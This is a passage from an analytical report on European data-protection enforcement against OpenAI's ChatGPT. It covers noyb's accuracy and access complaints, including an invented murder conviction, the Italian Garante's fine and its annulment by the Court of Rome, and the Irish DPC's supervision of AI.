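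noyb's position is also costly. If a chatbot may not generate data about people unless its results are accurate, one that makes occasional mistakes could hardly discuss any living person. A more modest demand would be that ChatGPT admit when it does not know a date. noyb itself complained that ChatGPT had guessed instead of doing so, and an answer that gives no date cannot get the date wrong.

Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* argued that noyb had gone too far. Its question is fair, because OpenAI may have no record of Schrems' birthday that an engineer could open and edit. This matters for the right of access, which presupposes data to copy, but less for accuracy, since the GDPR covers using and disclosing personal data as well as storing them. A statement that Schrems was born on a particular day is information about him even if ChatGPT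 gives a different day each time.

The complaint also covered the access request. noyb said that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what data it processed, where the data came from or who had received it, even though a company can keep records of what it trains on. According to noyb's case log (*C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*), OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply on 22 June 2024, which noyb still considered incomplete.

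### The invented murder conviction

The second complaint, which noyb filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, concerned a more harmful error than a wrong birthday. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused or convicted him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and his number of sons, with an age gap close to the real one (noyb, 2025).

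Holmen had complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. He most feared that somebody might read the answer and believe it, since some people think "there is no smoke without fire". His case fits the taskforce's reasoning about readers, because the true details make the false story more credible and a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not tell readers which part is false.

noyb relied on the accuracy principle alone. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of his data and suggested a fine.

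noyb argues briefly that the output was false, that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to ensure accuracy, and that OpenAI therefore broke the law. noyb does not name a reasonable step that OpenAI failed to take, and a false answer does not prove that OpenAI failed to take one. The burden of proof helps noyb because it falls on OpenAI, as it does for the scraping safeguards. noyb is less persuasive when it treats OpenAI's statement that outputs may be inaccurate as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply.

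OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved with web search. noyb agreed that the change had helped, since ChatGPT now searched the web when asked about a person and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argued that the false data might remain inside the system, partly because OpenAI trains on users' conversations by default. It also argued that the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as much as to data it shares.

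That last point is right, but it is not clear what data OpenAI still held. The original conversation was still available through a link, and OpenAI could delete it. The model may never have stored a claim about a murder in Trondheim, and may have assembled the story from patterns in real crime reports. In that case there would be no false entry to erase, only a tendency to generate false claims about people on whom it had little information. Web search reduces that tendency when it works. Because OpenAI made this improvement, noyb could argue that a useful technical step was available, though perhaps not yet when Holmen asked his question.

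Fine-tuning a model to give correct facts about Holmen would require OpenAI to put more information about him into it, a drawback that noyb does not discuss. Training the model to respond that it has no information about him would probably suit him better.

### OpenAI's removal process

OpenAI now has a form for people who want to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. OpenAI describes the process in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Applicants have to prove their identity, link to the relevant conversations and explain why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, taking into account their role in public life, the age of the information and the harm it does them.

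Search engines make similar judgments about links to old news stories, and the approach seems reasonable for true information. It fits invented information less well, because there is little public interest in an invented murder conviction. OpenAI also says that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts and expects people to supply reliable evidence. Holmen could perhaps have sent a certificate showing that he had no criminal record, but other invented claims are harder to disprove, such as that a teacher once harassed a colleague.

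The process also depends on people finding out what ChatGPT generates about them for other users, which most will never do. The taskforce's fairness principle was about prompts, but its objection to passing business risks on to data subjects seems relevant here too. If OpenAI relied mainly on this form to deal with false statements, the people ChatGPT described would be doing much of the company's accuracy checking.

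### The request for training data

In the third case, a person asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model, the legal basis for using it, and the names of the third parties that had supplied or received it. Dissatisfied with the reply, they complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), dated 9 May 2025, describes what followed.

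OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 16 October 2024, with a copy of the personal data it held, the categories of data and information about sharing, retention and training. The person was still dissatisfied because the system did not make their data easy to access, and they also raised their right to object to training. On 4 November OpenAI explained that its training data are unstructured and lack the kind of index a search engine has, which would let it find everything about one individual. It can search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this will not find every mention of the person.

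OpenAI had searched for this person's email address and found nothing, which is weak evidence that the training data contained nothing about them. Keller's post on the patients' forum gave her name and illness but quite possibly no email address, in which case the same search would have missed it. A search for her name might have found the post along with pages about many other Marta Kellers, and OpenAI would have had to work out which were about her.

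On the taskforce's view, OpenAI should not be able to use the lack of an index as a defence if it could have designed its systems differently. But an index of everybody mentioned in a scrape of the web would itself be a privacy problem, because it would amount to a file on each of them. Under Article 11 GDPR, a controller does not have to collect or keep extra information just to identify people if its purpose does not require identification. People can still use their rights if they supply details that identify them. Article 11 may be OpenAI's best legal argument, although it does not appear in the DPC's record. It would not excuse OpenAI from running a reasonable search on the details a person provides.

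In response to the objection, OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The promise did not cover models OpenAI had already trained, and the filter has the same weakness as the search.

The DPC considered that OpenAI had now provided the requested data. It asked the complainant to respond by a deadline if they were unhappy with the outcome, received no reply, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. The record therefore describes the dispute as resolved "in its entirety", although the complainant's last reported message expressed dissatisfaction. The settlement gave the complainant more than they had received in 2023, but the DPC did not have to decide whether searching for an email address satisfies the right of access.

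## What regulators, courts and OpenAI did after the report

Italy's Garante relied on the taskforce report when it fined OpenAI in November 2024. Its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), repeated the taskforce's reasoning on accuracy but left that point undecided because Ireland's DPC had by then become OpenAI's lead authority. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the rest of the decision, holding that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland.

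### The Italian fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, three weeks before the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's European establishment. It adopted its decision on 2 November and published it on 20 December. It found five breaches:

- OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT.
- Its privacy policy was only in English and hard to read before signing up, and it did not tell users or non-users about training on their data.
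- It did not verify users' ages.
- It did not report the data breach of March 2023 to the Garante.
- It did not properly carry out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante made only a narrow finding on legal basis, that OpenAI had not proved it chose one in time. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, but its impact assessment existed only in drafts, the earliest dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT launched. The Garante referred the harder question, whether legitimate interest was a valid choice at all, to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

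The Garante passed the question of whether OpenAI had also breached the accuracy principle to the Irish DPC. It reasoned that OpenAI was still developing its accuracy measures, so any breach was still going on when the DPC took over. Accounts differ on whether the Garante itself found a breach. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists one among the violations in its introduction, but later correctly says that the Garante passed the question to Ireland.

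The Garante treated some of the five violations as more serious than others. OpenAI had reported the data breach to the Irish authority, assuming it would tell the others, and at most 440 Italian users were affected. The Garante considered this violation minor. It judged the information campaign much more harshly, because OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers without agreeing the content first.

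The fine was €15 million, which Chiara puts at 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, using this power for the first time. OpenAI had argued that the breaches lasted only from November 2022 to March 2023, but the Garante replied that they ended only because it had intervened. It added that the breaches potentially affected everyone in Italy with information about them on the public web, not just ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users there.

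OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. It disputed the Garante's competence, the application of the GDPR to its service from the day it launched, the individual findings and the penalties. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the campaign order. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

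Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). She accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante was not competent, and did not examine the other nine. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. WSGR, a law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that its client had won a "landmark" case.

The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that opens its first European establishment in the middle of a case. The judge therefore treated Opinion 8/2019 as an authoritative guide, although it is not binding legislation. The EDPB had adopted the opinion at the request of the French and Swedish authorities.

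Under that opinion, a company that creates its first European establishment during a proceeding can benefit from the one-stop-shop. The authority handling the case must then transfer it to the new lead authority. Competence can move in this way until an authority adopts a final decision.

The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024. But it had not decided the case by 15 February, when the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland. She held that the Garante had to transfer the file from that date, and that its November decision was unlawful.

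The Garante had argued that the opinion covered only continuing infringements, and that a completed infringement, such as the failure to report the data breach in March 2023, stayed with the authority that was competent at the time. It relied on a paragraph in which the Board had written that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing infringements. The judge took "mainly" to mean that the opinion covered completed infringements too. She thought the Board was observing that a company is more likely to move during a long infringement than during a short one.

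She also thought the Garante's approach would be unworkable. A court would have to examine the merits to establish whether an infringement had ended before it could decide whether the authority had been competent to act. Several authorities might also end up handling parts of the same case, as had happened here.

The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of an infringement should govern it. The judge replied that the facts had changed, not the law, because OpenAI now had an Irish establishment. She added that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin. She also found that the exceptions for purely local cases, urgent provisional measures and cases that the lead authority declines to handle did not apply.

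The judgment casts doubt on the taskforce's assumption that national authorities would keep jurisdiction over infringements that ended before 15 February 2024. The Garante had divided its case on the same basis. The judge did not mention the taskforce's report.

Her argument about legal certainty is good, because the date of a decision is much easier to establish than the date when an infringement involving a language model ended. Her argument about "mainly" is weaker. The word shows that the Board had not ruled out completed infringements, but not that it had thought through what should happen to them.

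### Whether anyone can still rule on the launch

Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judgment may leave no authority able to act on OpenAI's conduct at the launch. The Garante may have lost its competence, and the DPC may never have acquired any, because the DPC's competence comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which the DPC had not recognised when the alleged breaches took place.

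They illustrate the risk with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no establishment in the EU. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could halt all of those cases by gaining recognition for an office shortly before the first fine.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), it presumes that the DPC will deal with the allegations. Opinion 8/2019 supports this view because it provides for the case to continue before the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not act on earlier events. But a court in Rome cannot settle an Irish regulator's powers, and OpenAI would probably contest them in Ireland. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to answer the question.

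The Garante could also appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, as PPC Land noted in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). No appeal appears to be public, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment.

### noyb's complaint and the dispute over Ireland

noyb's complaint about Max Schrems's date of birth ran into the same dispute over competence. noyb filed it in Vienna about ten weeks after the DPC had recognised OpenAI Ireland, but it named the American company as the controller and asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop-shop.

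On 23 May 2024, the date of the taskforce report, the Austrian authority tried to get the two sides to settle and said it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland, according to noyb's case log. In July it withheld one of OpenAI's letters as confidential, then confirmed that the letter was not confidential. By then it had already sent noyb the full text. In September it concluded that the case was not for Austria alone. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC on 20 January 2025 and was still pending late that year, some 19 months after noyb filed it.

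noyb objects to Irish leadership because it thinks the Dublin office lacks real power over decisions about ChatGPT. The EDPB's Opinion 04/2024, adopted two days before the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland, gives this argument some support. According to that opinion, a company's central administration in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how to use the data and can have those decisions carried out. If managers in San Francisco still make the decisions about training, the one-stop-shop arguably should not apply. The Rome court did not go into this. It treated OpenAI Ireland as the company's "single establishment" on the strength of the DPC's recognition.

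There is still a good case for a single lead authority. OpenAI runs much the same service in Vienna and Oslo, so separate investigations duplicate work and could end in contradictory orders about one model. The Board can also overrule the lead authority. When other regulators objected to the DPC's draft decision on WhatsApp, the Board required a higher fine than the DPC had planned, and WhatsApp was fined €225 million.

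noyb's deeper worry is that the DPC will not use its powers. It says that companies have paid only 0.6% of the fines the DPC has announced, as PPC Land (2026) reports. The figure is striking, but it partly reflects the courts, where companies are contesting billions of euros in penalties.

The DPC completed four large inquiries in 2025 and imposed over €530 million in fines, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. Almost all of that came from one decision on TikTok's data transfers. The DPC also concluded 208 cross-border complaints that year, 43% more than in 2024.

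By March 2026 no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on the launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Poland's authority, which was handling Olejnik's complaint, was among those that had not. noyb filed its Norwegian complaint about the invented murder conviction 13 months after the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland, so Norway's authority also has to address whether it is competent to handle the complaint.

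### The DPC's supervision by engagement

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) often works with companies before it considers formal action. It described this approach in September 2026 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss new products with the DPC, ideally before they process anyone's data, and its staff try to get them to fix problems before launch. This supervision is separate from complaints and formal inquiries. The DPC said it had secured significant improvements in compliance and expected more cases about AI agents, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

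Meta is the best example of what this can achieve. In June 2024 it agreed to pause plans to train AI on European adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, better ways to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter outputs.

The DPC can also be tougher. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against the social network X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

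Early engagement lets the DPC change a product before it affects anyone, while the Garante's fine came almost two years after ChatGPT's launch. But early engagement depends on companies coming forward. OpenAI had no European establishment in November 2022, so the DPC would probably not have reviewed ChatGPT before its release. The discussions are also mostly private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the DPC asked for enough.

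The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) latest intervention is more public. On 4 December 2026 it published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), about software that can act for users inside their email and messaging accounts. Several global technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach, but committed not to after talks with the DPC.

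The DPC says that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. This is firmer than the taskforce's position on prompts, where it mainly asked OpenAI to inform users clearly about training. One reason for the DPC's position is the effect on people who write to somebody without knowing that the recipient's AI agent can read their messages. Marta Keller, from the earlier hypothetical case, would be in this position if she emailed her sick note to a manager who had connected an agent to the inbox.

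The DPC also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special category data, and said its talks on this were continuing. It did not name the companies, so OpenAI may or may not be among them. In the statement, the DPC did not announce a formal inquiry or mention the files on ChatGPT that other authorities had sent to Dublin. It said only that it would check that the companies kept their commitments and take further regulatory action where necessary.

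### Guidance without decisions

A Cross-Border Data Forum article sums up Europe's record on generative AI as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". Its author recalls an official at another national authority saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that a decision on OpenAI was ready and would come out very soon. The decision had still not come out in March 2026. Meanwhile, authorities kept publishing guidance on scraping and training.

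In February 2025, about two weeks after the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, the Board widened the taskforce's remit beyond ChatGPT and planned a quick response team for urgent cases. This gave the authorities a way to coordinate on companies such as DeepSeek that have no lead authority.

In the same month as the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Other companies can learn something about the law from that case, but they can't learn from the Rome judgment whether OpenAI's training was lawful. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land.

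The forum's author accepts that pressure from regulators changed products even without lasting fines, and credits the Garante with OpenAI's privacy notice, training opt-out and age checks. The evidence on the opt-out is mixed. OpenAI told the Garante that users could object to training from the day ChatGPT launched, at first by contacting support staff and from February 2023 through an online form. But it confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT had no such option until the Garante intervened. This confirmation is good evidence that the order made a difference, because it comes from OpenAI and concerns the people least able to protect themselves.

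The author also thinks that the investigations and the taskforce helped push OpenAI to establish itself in Europe. That can be only partly right, since OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's order and three weeks before the Board created the taskforce. The pressure may still have led the subsidiary to become the controller sooner, in February 2024, and that change caused the Garante to lose its case.
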